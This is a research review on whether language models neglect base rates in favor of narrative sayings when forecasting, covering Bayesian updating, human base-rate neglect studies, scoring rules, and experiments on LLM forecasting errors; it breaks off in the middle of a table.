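# Do language models favor narrative rules of thumb over base rates when predicting?

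## What base rates and narrative rules of thumb are, and how to tell which one a forecaster used

A forecaster can start from how often events of a given kind happen, or from an account of why this particular event will or will not happen. One of the 399 questions in a 2019 forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence community was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, use these two rationales to illustrate what psychologists call the inside view, which considers only the details of the case, and the outside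 view, which compares the case with others like it.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer forecasting questions too. They learned from text that includes much commentary on sport, politics and markets, and they may repeat its sayings when they should start from how often such events happen and then adjust for the facts of the case. It is hard to tell whether they do this, because several different mistakes can produce the same probability.

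### Frequencies, sayings and accidents

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a class of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. Forecasters who count correctly can still get different base rates if they choose different reference classes. For example, a forecaster who looks at three-month periods since the start of 2018 finds no North Korean launch of the relevant kind, while one who starts a year earlier finds at least one. *Case features* are the facts that distinguish the event in question from the others in its class. In this example, they might include the state of talks with Washington in the summer of 2019.

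A *narrative rule of thumb* is a general saying about how events turn out, which commentators repeat and apply without checking how often it holds. A famous example from English football is that 2-0 is a dangerous lead because the leading side grows complacent. Sky Sports checked this against 28 years of Premier League results and found that it was wrong. Of the 3,087 times a team held a two-goal lead, it won 89.6%, drew 7.6% and lost 2.8%. A two-goal lead was also safer than a one-goal lead, after which teams lost 17.4% of the time.

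Unlike the saying about 2-0 leads, which is false of a large body of cases, a *spurious precedent* is a pattern that does fit past cases, but only by chance, so it does not predict new ones. American presidential elections have produced many of these. Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind xkcd, explained why in an interview, WFSU's *The 'Truths' Of Politics Not Quite So True* (2012). There had been only 56 such elections, and there are almost unlimited historical facts to compare them with. He listed streaks in his comic with the year each one ended. For example, no Republican had won without Vermont until George W. Bush did in 2000.

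A pundit doesn't have to search much to find a fact that matches every past result by chance. Suppose there have been ten contests, and the pundit has 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts about each, with either answer equally likely. The chance that a given fact matches all ten results is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that none of the 1,000 facts does is (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 38%. So the chance that at least one fact has a perfect record is about 62%, even though none of them has anything to do with the outcome. A pundit can also use a fact that was wrong all ten times, by saying "the favorite loses whenever this happens." Counting those facts too raises the chance to about 86%.

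Pundits can also revise a rule after it fails. Before the 2000 election, Steve Hirdt of the statistics company Elias Sports Bureau noticed a pattern involving the Washington Redskins, an American football team. Since 1940, the party in power had kept the presidency whenever the team won its last home game before the vote, and lost it whenever the team lost. When the pattern failed in 2004, Hirdt revised the rule so that a split between the popular vote and the Electoral College in one election reversed the prediction for the next. The revised rule has been right in two of the five elections since.

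### How much the facts of the case should count

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds. Odds set the chance that an event happens against the chance that it does not, so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. The rule is then a single multiplication:

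odds after the evidence = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. Counting cases gives the same result. If the event happens in 20 of 100 comparable cases, and a warning sign appears in 12 of those 20 (60%) and in 24 of the other 80 (30%), then the sign appears in 36 cases and the event follows in 12 of them, or 33%.

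*Base-rate neglect* means giving the base rate less weight than probability theory requires when specific information is present. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, express the degree of neglect as an exponent on the base-rate odds. An exponent of 1 is Bayes' rule. An exponent of 0 is complete neglect, where the forecaster in the example behaves as if the starting odds were even, doubles them to 2 to 1, and says 67%. With an exponent of one half, the starting odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2, doubling them gives even odds, and the forecaster says 50%.

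Ignoring the base rate can make a forecast too cautious as well as overconfident, though textbook examples draw attention to the overconfidence. Benjamin and colleagues work through a medical test that is right 90% of the time, for a disease that 5% of the people tested have. After a positive result, the chance of disease is about 32%, but someone who ignores the base rate says 90%. Most results are negative, however, and after a negative result the patient is more than 99% likely to be healthy. Someone who ignores the base rate again says only 90%. Neglect makes a forecast too cautious when the evidence agrees with the base rate, as it usually does, so a cautious forecast doesn't show that the forecaster gave the base rate enough weight.

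### Four errors that look alike

Suppose a team leads 2-0 at half-time, and the base rate for a win from that position is 90%. Someone asks four forecasters how likely the team is to win.

One answers 70%, because 2-0 is a dangerous lead. This forecaster is repeating a saying.

Another forecaster also answers 70%, because the team's best defender is limping and the opponents have brought on a fast winger. These details deserve some weight, but to lower the odds from 9:1 to 7:3, they would have to be nearly four times as likely in matches where the lead slips as in matches where it holds. A limp is hardly that strong a sign, so this forecast shows base-rate neglect.

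A third forecaster answers 90%, even though the referee has just sent off two of the leading side's players. The frequency is true, but the forecaster has applied it to a case it no longer fits.

The last forecaster looks up the bookmakers' odds and answers 88%. This forecaster has copied the *market consensus*, the probability implied by prediction-market prices or bookmakers' odds at the time of the forecast.

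The first two forecasters gave the same number, so the number alone can't distinguish them. The forecaster who ignored the two dismissals gave history too much weight, while the one who worried about the limp gave it too little, so advice that corrects one mistake will make the other worse. Copying the market counts as an error here, even though the copyist will often have the best record of the four, because the copied figure adds nothing to the market's forecast and fails whenever the market fails. It also doesn't show how the forecaster would reason alone.

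A misapplied frequency can look like a sound base rate, as Missouri's voting record shows. The state backed the winner in 25 of the 26 presidential elections from 1904 to 2004, according to Smart Politics' *Don't Sleep on Ohio* (2020). Even with fifty states to search through, a record that good is very unlikely to arise by chance, so Missouri had presumably resembled the country in relevant ways. Then it stopped resembling the country, and Barack Obama won without it in 2008. In July 2020, Smart Politics pointed to Ohio as the state whose streak was still running, but that November Ohio voted for Donald Trump and Joe Biden won the election.

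### Why a forecaster's stated reasons do not settle it

Some sayings are accurate. Economists who tested common beliefs about football found that German teams do often score in the last minutes and that referees do tend to favor the home side, but they found no robust evidence that a team plays better after losing a player to a red card. So a forecaster who writes "home teams get the decisions" may be reporting a frequency or repeating a saying, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

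Forecasters also don't report their own methods reliably. Karvetski and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events between 2010 and 2015. In the project's fourth year, volunteers ticked a box to report whether they had considered a comparison class (another name for a reference class). The researchers also trained a program to estimate the same thing from the volunteers' written explanations. The two measures correlated at only .29. The program's estimate correlated with accuracy at .33, compared with .15 for the ticked boxes.

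Even that is a measure of vocabulary. The program had learned to look for words such as "year", "last" and "average", so it detects when forecasters mention frequencies, which they can do without using them. People who write about past cases may usually have counted some, but it is far from clear that a language model has, since it can write "historically" in front of any number.

### The test that would settle it

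An experiment can show whether a forecaster used the base rate, the story or both, which reading its explanations cannot. One test changes the base rate and keeps the story fixed. If the evidence in the story has a likelihood ratio of 2, raising the base rate from 20% to 80% should raise the forecast from 33% to 89%. A forecaster who neglects base rates says 67% both times. A second test keeps the base rate at 20% and swaps in a story with a likelihood ratio of one half. The forecast should fall from 33% to 11%, but a forecaster who only repeats the base rate stays at 20%. A saying that contains no new facts has a likelihood ratio of 1, so adding it to the question should not change the forecast.

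Kahneman and Tversky (1973) used the first half of this design in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told one group of people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. Researchers don't need to know how strongly a description suggests an engineer, because its likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out when the groups' odds are compared. The odds in the 70-engineer group should be 5.44 times the odds in the 30-engineer group, so if the 30-engineer group gives a description 50%, the 70-engineer group should give it about 84%. The average answers were 50% in the 30-engineer group and 55% in the 70-engineer group.

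The participants knew how to use a base rate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man chosen at random and gave no description, the typical answers were 30% and 70%, which were correct for the two groups. The experimenters also described a man called "Dick" (thirty, married, able, well liked), and wrote the description to contain nothing that bore on his profession. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups. An uninformative description was enough to make people drop a frequency they would otherwise have used. If a forecaster responds to sayings at all, one would expect them to displace base rates in the same way.

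One objection to the study is that participants may have doubted that the descriptions were random draws, which would make the stated proportions matter less. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* cites experiments in which participants watched the random sampling or did it themselves, and the neglect shrank considerably. The objection therefore explains part of the effect. Tests on language models have the same problem, because the model needs a reason to rely on the stated frequency, and for a real event it may have learned a different one in training.

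### What the research on people found

Later reviews concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent, according to Benjamin and colleagues. Pooling 14 papers of abstract experiments with urns and chips gave an average exponent of 0.61, where 1 would mean weighting base rates correctly and 0 would mean ignoring them. People still do badly on the best-known puzzle, in which 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in an accident as green. The chance that the cab was green is 41%. In the study that Benjamin and colleagues describe, about one person in ten came near that figure, and the most common answer was 80%, which is the witness's reliability.

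The same experiments found that people also underweight the new evidence, which is a practical reason to vary both the frequency and the story. Using data on spun coins, Benjamin and colleagues show that an analyst who overlooks this underweighting can end up concluding that people treated a base rate as evidence against the outcome it favored.

Averages can also hide differences between individuals. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, modeled participants one at a time over a wide range of problems. They found one cluster of people who almost entirely ignored the base rate and another who almost entirely accounted for it. If half a group answers the cab problem with 80% and half with 41%, the average is about 60%, even though no one gave an answer near that.

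*Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning* (Beucler, Purcell and colleagues, 2025) varied group proportions and the strength of the stereotype independently in the same experiment. Each of the 151 participants made 240 quick judgments about people drawn from mixed groups, such as 50 bodybuilders and 950 accountants, based on a word such as "muscular". Stereotypes dominated the answers of 54% of participants and base rates those of 17%, while 28% used both in a more balanced way. This split is less tidy than two clusters, but it also shows large differences between people. The type of problem matters as well. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) found that people relied on the prior odds in urn problems and neglected them in problems like the one about the cabs.

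Participants in all of these puzzles are given the base rate, but political experts have to find one themselves. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years recording how accurate their predictions were. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that about 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions and, on average, did slightly better than random guessing but slightly worse than a simple formula that always predicted more of the same. The better experts differed from the worse in how they thought. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea to every subject, sounded confident, and often wrote "moreover". Foxes drew on many sources, wrote "however", and were more accurate. Swedroe remarks in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, a column on Tetlock's work, that the press prefers hedgehogs, who tell tight, simple stories. If so, published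 commentary overrepresents the less accurate forecasters.

Among the Good Judgment volunteers, too, forecasters whose explanations made more use of comparison classes tended to be more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of .32 for this group and .18 for the paid participants in the 2019 tournament. Both correlations are modest, and they don't show whether counting past cases made anyone more accurate or whether careful people are simply more likely to count past cases and to forecast well.

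### Scoring a forecast

Comparisons of this kind usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

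*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals studied, and Gardner and Tetlock attribute this to the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after prompt feedback.

The 100 cases from the worked example show how the two measures differ. The event happened in 12 of the 36 cases with the warning sign and in 8 of the 64 without it.

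| Forecaster | Forecast with the sign | Forecast without it | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines base rate and evidence | 33% | 12.5% | 0.150 |
| Gives the base rate every time | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Ignores the base rate | 67% | 36% | 0.226 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

The forecaster who ignores the base rate is badly calibrated, since the events given 67% happened a third of the time. The one who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but has learned nothing about any particular case. This makes perhaps surprisingly little difference to the score. Careful use of the evidence scores only 0.01 better than always giving the base rate, but more than 0.07 better than ignoring the base rate. A stronger sign would widen the first gap, but with one this weak, a forecaster who knows only the historical frequency is difficult to beat.

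## Controlled tests: textbook base-rate problems and bare series of numbers

The result of a match can't show whether a forecaster's 70% chance of a win was the right figure. In a controlled test, the experimenter knows the right answer, or at least which details should make little difference, and can ask a language model the question hundreds of times with and without those details. Researchers have done this with textbook probability puzzles and with series of numbers presented without any story.

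### Adding a story to a question

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B) pairs of questions that differed in one detail. In one pair, a company plans to launch eco-friendly cleaning products, and the model estimates the chance of success on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The second version adds that another company recently launched a similar line and increased its market share by 25%.

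The researchers treated the answer to the plain version as correct, so any change counted as bias. Over 3,000 pairs, the added details lowered the average estimate by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. About a fifth of the answers moved by more than one step on the scale. These figures pool 30 biases, only one of which is base-rate neglect, and upward and downward shifts partly cancel out. They show that weak details move the models' estimates, but not how much weight the models give to base rates.

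The right shift is also not necessarily zero. Suppose a forecaster knows of 100 similar product launches, of which 40 succeeded. One more success makes 41 out of 101, or 40.6%, a change too small to register on the scale. But a forecaster who knows of no other launches and starts at 50% could reasonably go up to 67% after hearing of one success, using a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession. A big shift is clearly a mistake only if the forecaster already has a base rate.

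Huang and colleagues also tried telling the models to rely only on objective facts. On judgment questions like this one, the instruction lowered agreement with the plain version's answers by 4.4 points instead of raising it.

The judgment questions came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), in which Malberg, Moor and colleagues found that all 20 models they tested were significantly biased on at least some of the 30 measures. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers 45 models and 220 scenarios written by psychologists, and reports answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. That range is so wide that a general estimate of how biased language models are would be of little use.

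Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested the use of base rates more directly. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked how likely it was that the man was the doctor. Then they said that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) had recently performed surgery, and asked again. The models also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Each model's second answer was close to the one the researchers calculated from the model's own figures.

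This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in at least 99% of sessions the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If nurses never operate, whoever operated must be the doctor, so a forecaster who ignored the base rate would give the same answer as one who used it correctly. Question order also mattered. Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions where it estimated the surgery figures first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

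In later experiments, Vitali and Banaji asked the models to judge a hypothetical person who had reasoned in the same way. The models condemned that person more strongly than people had in the original experiments. So a model can use a base rate in its own answer and criticize someone else for using one, which is another reason not to infer its method from its comments.

### Puzzles that models may remember

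In the best-known puzzle about stories and probability, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely, but many people choose it because it fits the description. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. It matters for forecasting because a scenario can become more convincing as details are added, even though added details never make it more likely.

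Earlier language models also made this mistake. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found conjunction errors in GPT-3.5. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) tested models of the GPT-4 generation and reported that they often chose the answer that made the better story over the one that probability theory requires.

Newer models may do better because their training data includes the solutions. Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities rather than text, for other software to use. Jev was right in all 500 responses to a conjunction problem taken from the original research. The researchers then wrote a new version, which again asked whether a person was more likely to hold a certain job, or to hold that job and belong to an activist group. Jev was wrong in all 500 responses,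 and on average gave the correct option a probability of less than 3%. In 15,000 further responses to 30 conjunction problems, it was wrong 54% of the time. Rewording doesn't always cause errors, though, as Jev was right every time on three adapted trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong.

Models that reason at length before answering might be safer than Jev, which is built for fast judgments. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested several of these models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, on 97 famous puzzles and on versions that the researchers had made trivially easy. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. They can never all end up the same color, but proving this takes some ingenuity. The easy version has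 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

The models did well on the originals but tended to fail the easy versions, often by reusing steps from the harder solution. Every model did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the setting, for example to football fans who switch teams. So the models could often do the reasoning, and they failed at least partly because they had memorized the famous version.

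The same precaution works for base-rate puzzles. A model that has read about the blue and green cabs can answer 41% from memory. If the experimenter makes 85% of the cabs green instead of blue, and the equally reliable witness still says green, the correct answer rises to 96%. Also replacing the cabs with something else makes it even harder for a model to succeed by recognizing the puzzle.

### Coin tosses and stock returns

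A series of numbers gives a model past outcomes to learn from, without characters or a plot. In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian told GPT-4o mini that 100 coin flips had produced 70 of one result and 30 of the other, or that balls drawn from a bag had split the same way between black and white. The model then predicted either the next outcome or the next ten. The best strategy is to name the more common outcome every time, which is right 70% of the time. People often name it only about 70% of the time, a habit called probability matching that lowers their success rate to 58%.

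GPT-4o mini nearly always named the more common outcome when it had to predict a single one. When it had to predict ten, it named that outcome 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls. Those predictions would be right about 62% and 64% of the time. The model didn't match the frequencies, and it would have been right more often by always naming the more common outcome.

The model also miscounted. When the prompt listed all 100 results, it usually tallied them before predicting, and got the totals wrong. One tally had 62 black balls and 48 white, which adds up to 110. But giving the model the correct totals made no significant difference to its predictions overall, so miscounting can't have been the only problem.

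In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with real data. They used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do in the coming week. They gave GPT-4o the same task and a table of the ten stocks' returns over the previous 12 weeks. They left out the company names, which made it harder for the model to recall what had happened next.

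Over such short periods, stock returns tend to reverse, so recent winners do worse than recent losers. GPT-4o instead ranked recent winners highest and gave the most weight to the last three weeks. As a result, the stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse. The human contestants also extrapolated, and the correlation between their average rankings and the model's was 0.28.

The researchers varied the test in several ways, and the model kept extrapolating:

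- They replaced the table with price charts.
- They used monthly returns for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar forecasts to GPT-4o's on this version.
- They relabeled the returns as quarterly changes in cash flow.
- They simulated returns that tended to reverse from one period to the next.

Changing the prompt reduced the extrapolation by about 30% at best. The most effective method was to have GPT-4o reflect on a research paper about investors' expectations and then rewrite its own prompt.

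This seems to conflict with *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which tested language models on classic questions from psychology. Chen and colleagues summarize it as finding humanlike distortions in the models' preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. The type of question may explain the difference. In one prompt, an unbiased coin has been tossed 150 times, the last toss was heads, and the model has to give the chance of tails on the next toss. The word "unbiased" implies that the chance is 50%, whereas a table of returns doesn't show what process produced it.

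In another test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for a stock in each of 500 randomly chosen cases. They asked for an expected return and a range that should contain the next month's return 80% of the time. The average forecast was 2.0% a month, compared with an average return of 1.38% in the historical data and an average outcome of 1.12%. The model's ranges contained the outcome 69% of the time. Ranges taken directly from the historical data, which was the base rate in this test, contained it 78% of the time.

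### Growth that suddenly stops

More capable models usually make better forecasts, but Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an exception. They simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew faster and faster until a public-health measure brought them down. The models received the first 60 days as a list of numbers, not identified as infections, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The measure always came after day 60, so the list never included the decline.

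Continuing the curve over that period gives impossible case counts. With the simulation's settings at their midpoints, early cases double about every three days. Another 210 days at that rate would multiply them by more than a billion trillion, but the population is at most a million.

The researchers ranked the models by an index of general capability and compared the ranking with how well each model forecast. On the epidemics, more capable models tended to forecast worse. The correlation was −0.62 across 27 models, on a scale from −1 (the more capable model always did worse) to +1 (it always did better).

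The researchers built a control in which the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar sudden drop. Here the correlation was +0.61, and it stayed positive when the drop was permanent, so sudden drops alone don't put the more capable models at a disadvantage. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes from accelerating growth combined with a break. They didn't test accelerating growth without a break, where continuing the curve would presumably have been a good forecast.

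To see where the error lies, it helps to know how the researchers measured it. Each model gave five figures for each future date, from one that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time to one that it should fall below 90% of the time. These describe a whole range of possible outcomes, which the researchers scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

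Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the number will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and the bracket equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so a lower score is better.

Suppose the outcome is 100 cases. One forecaster gave a 10% chance of more than 200 cases, and another gave a 10% chance of more than two million. They might score the same on a question that asked only whether there would be more than 150 cases. Under CRPS, the second forecaster gets a penalty of at least 0.01 at every threshold from 100 up to two million, for a total of about 20,000 or more.

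The more capable models made this kind of error. Their high estimates rose with the growth, while their low estimates hardly moved. The same thing happened with real measles cases from 1,339 American state-seasons between 1928 and 1962. More capable models did better at forecasting two weeks ahead (the correlation between capability and performance was +0.64) but worse at sixteen weeks (−0.42, with a wide uncertainty range of −0.70 to −0.03). In a smaller version of the measles test that named the disease, turning on extended reasoning for three strong models barely changed their long-range scores.

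The measles data also show that these models don't always overshoot. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th-percentile forecasts, when about 90% should have, so the typical forecast was too low. More capable models were too low less often, but their overshoots were large enough to badly worsen their average. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stock forecasts also tended to be too low, though less severely, with 19% of returns above the top of the forecast range and 11% below the bottom.

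Comparing models from different companies can't separate the effects of size and training, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Two were "base" models, trained only to continue text, and two were "instruct" models, which Meta had trained further to act as assistants. Each received a list of numbers with no instructions and continued it. The table gives the average CRPS at 210 days, excluding the most extreme high and low results.

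| Llama 3.1 model | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, base | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, instruct | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion parameters, base | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion parameters, instruct | 3.6 × 10^16 | 5.8 |

Larger model size and further training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them worse still. A minority of extreme forecasts inflates the largest figure, but the median also rose, from 190 for the smaller base model to 23,000 for the larger instruct model.

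### What carries over to real forecasts

The Llama models received no words, so no story or saying in the question can explain why they departed from base rates. Narrative therefore can't be the only reason models do this. The stock test is less clear-cut because the prompt said the numbers were returns, and sayings about following market trends are common. Relabeling the numbers as cash flows made little difference, which is evidence against the influence of such sayings but doesn't rule it out, because "cash flows" is still a financial label.

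In both tests, the models relied on the recent record of one series and gave too little weight to how similar series had turned out. Rapid growth like that in the epidemic test never lasts for long. Ignoring this is much like base-rate neglect, except that the models are misled by a trend instead of a description. But telling models to distrust trends in general would be bad advice, because models that followed the trend did well on the straight-line series, and in Tetlock's research a formula that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the experts.

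Merrill and colleagues found that telling a model what the numbers represent sometimes supplied the missing base rate. When they named the country and start date for COVID-19 data, the correlation between model capability and accuracy went from −0.49 to +0.39, though the models may have remembered what actually happened. For periods of hyperinflation, naming the country and dates made no difference, even though four of the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6, given only a general description of Brazilian price data from the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

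Puzzles test a narrower skill than forecasting because they usually state the base rate or let the model supply one from general knowledge, whereas forecasters have to find their own. A correct answer to the cab problem shows at most that a model can combine two numbers it has been given. Failures on reworded puzzles are more informative, because they suggest that the wording of a real question will affect the forecast too. Imperatrice and colleagues found that wording can change a model's probabilities even when its chosen answer stays the same. In one problem, describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability that Jev gave to the risky option by 34 points on average, yet it still chose the safe option 97% of the time. A test that recorded only the choice would have missed nearly all of this change, which matters because forecasters are asked for probabilities.

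The epidemic results don't carry over directly to yes-or-no questions either. Merrill and colleagues also had models forecast the course of simulated strategy games. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the games (a correlation of +0.45), but worse when forecasting actual numbers, such as how much money a civilization would have, at the longest time horizon (−0.42). Most forecasting benchmarks for language models ask yes-or-no questions, so they would not detect this failure.

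## Whether the errors come from human commentary in the training text

Commentary can't explain the errors that models make on bare numbers, but it might explain others, such as a forecast that a team leading 2-0 is in danger. This would require commentators to overuse the saying that 2-0 is a dangerous lead, the model to learn to predict results from it, and later training not to correct the habit.

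### From a saying to a forecast

Commentators presumably mention a 2-0 lead more often when a team throws it away than when the team holds on for a dull win. Linguists use the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how often something appears in text and how often it happens. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which people do constantly but rarely write about. To show reporting bias in a forecasting saying, researchers would have to count how often the saying appears in a training corpus and compare that with how often it holds. Sky Sports has counted how often the saying about 2-0 leads holds, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often it appears in a training corpus.

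Training then rewards the model for predicting the next word. A model trained on many repetitions of the saying should complete "2-0 is a dangerous" with "lead", which is a correct prediction of the text. But the model won't necessarily underrate the leading team, because the same corpus contains thousands of match reports and results, and the model might draw on those when someone asks for a probability. So the second step needs evidence that models' judgments follow the text where the text and the world differ.

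Some evidence links models' judgments of fame to their training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used OLMo, a family of models with public training text. The models' judgments of how popular something was matched its frequency in that text more closely than its popularity on Wikipedia. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models comparing two things, such as two cities by population, often ignored figures they could state. One shortcut it examined was picking the more famous of the two. Ignoring a known figure resembles base-rate neglect. But fame is often a good cue (Mount Everest is famous because it is the tallest mountain), so relying on it is not always a mistake.

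The third step depends on what developers do after this first stage, which they call *pretraining*. They train the model further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, which could remove a bias, leave it unchanged or add a new one. Researchers can find out which happened by comparing the model before and after this further training.

### Errors that models share with people

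*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect models' forecasting errors with people's. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The questions had all resolved between 2019 and 2025, and the models answered with a single number and no explanation.

Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three models also overstated the chance of "yes", by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini.

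He then averaged the errors by topic and compared the models with the Metaculus crowd. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the correlation between the models' average errors and the crowd's was 0.87. The crowd can't have copied ChatGPT on those questions, so Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text, including "our base rate neglect, our narrative biases".

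The study didn't measure either of those. It compared forecasts with outcomes, and there are other explanations for all of its main results.

### How much of the correlation is the outcome itself

Both sets of errors in Spiro's correlation are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always say 50% therefore have identical errors on every question and a correlation of 1, even though neither favors one outcome over the other.

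Now suppose that two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, without consulting each other. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is then

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

which is almost the figure Spiro found. His models were much better than random numbers, with Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18, where random numbers would average 0.33. Accurate forecasts cancel part of the outcome, so it probably explains less of the models' correlation than this example suggests, and the models probably do share some real errors. But it isn't possible to tell how many from the 0.77. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to people's forecasts on the same questions.

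Comparing the forecasts with each other avoids the problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this with newer models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4's differed more. The researchers suggest that Grok 4's pretraining may have been different, which would fit the idea that forecasting habits come from training text, but they didn't test this. Forecasts can also be similar because they are right, and these models may have agreed partly because the researchers put the same background information in their prompts.

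*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. This method doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested language models' rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. The possible causes it lists include similar training text, features of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key. A mistake in the answer key shifts every model's error at once, much as the outcome does in Spiro's formula.

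### Why the models overstated "yes"

The models may overstate "yes" because they hedge toward 50%. If 35% of the events happened, a forecaster who always said 50% would overstate "yes" by 15 points, more than any of the three models did. Spiro found that when a model's forecast was about 50%, fewer than half of the events happened, as one would expect from a forecaster who doesn't know how rarely the events in such questions occur. A model could fail to use the base rate in this way without relying on a saying.

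Reporting bias could have the same effect, because journalists write more about things that happen than about things that don't. A tendency to answer "yes" is a less likely explanation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no". It also reports that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found a lean toward "no" in English.

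### Five topics and sixteen technology questions

The study's most directly relevant result on whether the errors come from human commentary is the correlation of 0.87 between models and people, calculated from five pairs of numbers. A positive error means forecasts were too high on average.

| Topic | Questions resolved before ChatGPT | Models' average error | Crowd's average error before ChatGPT |
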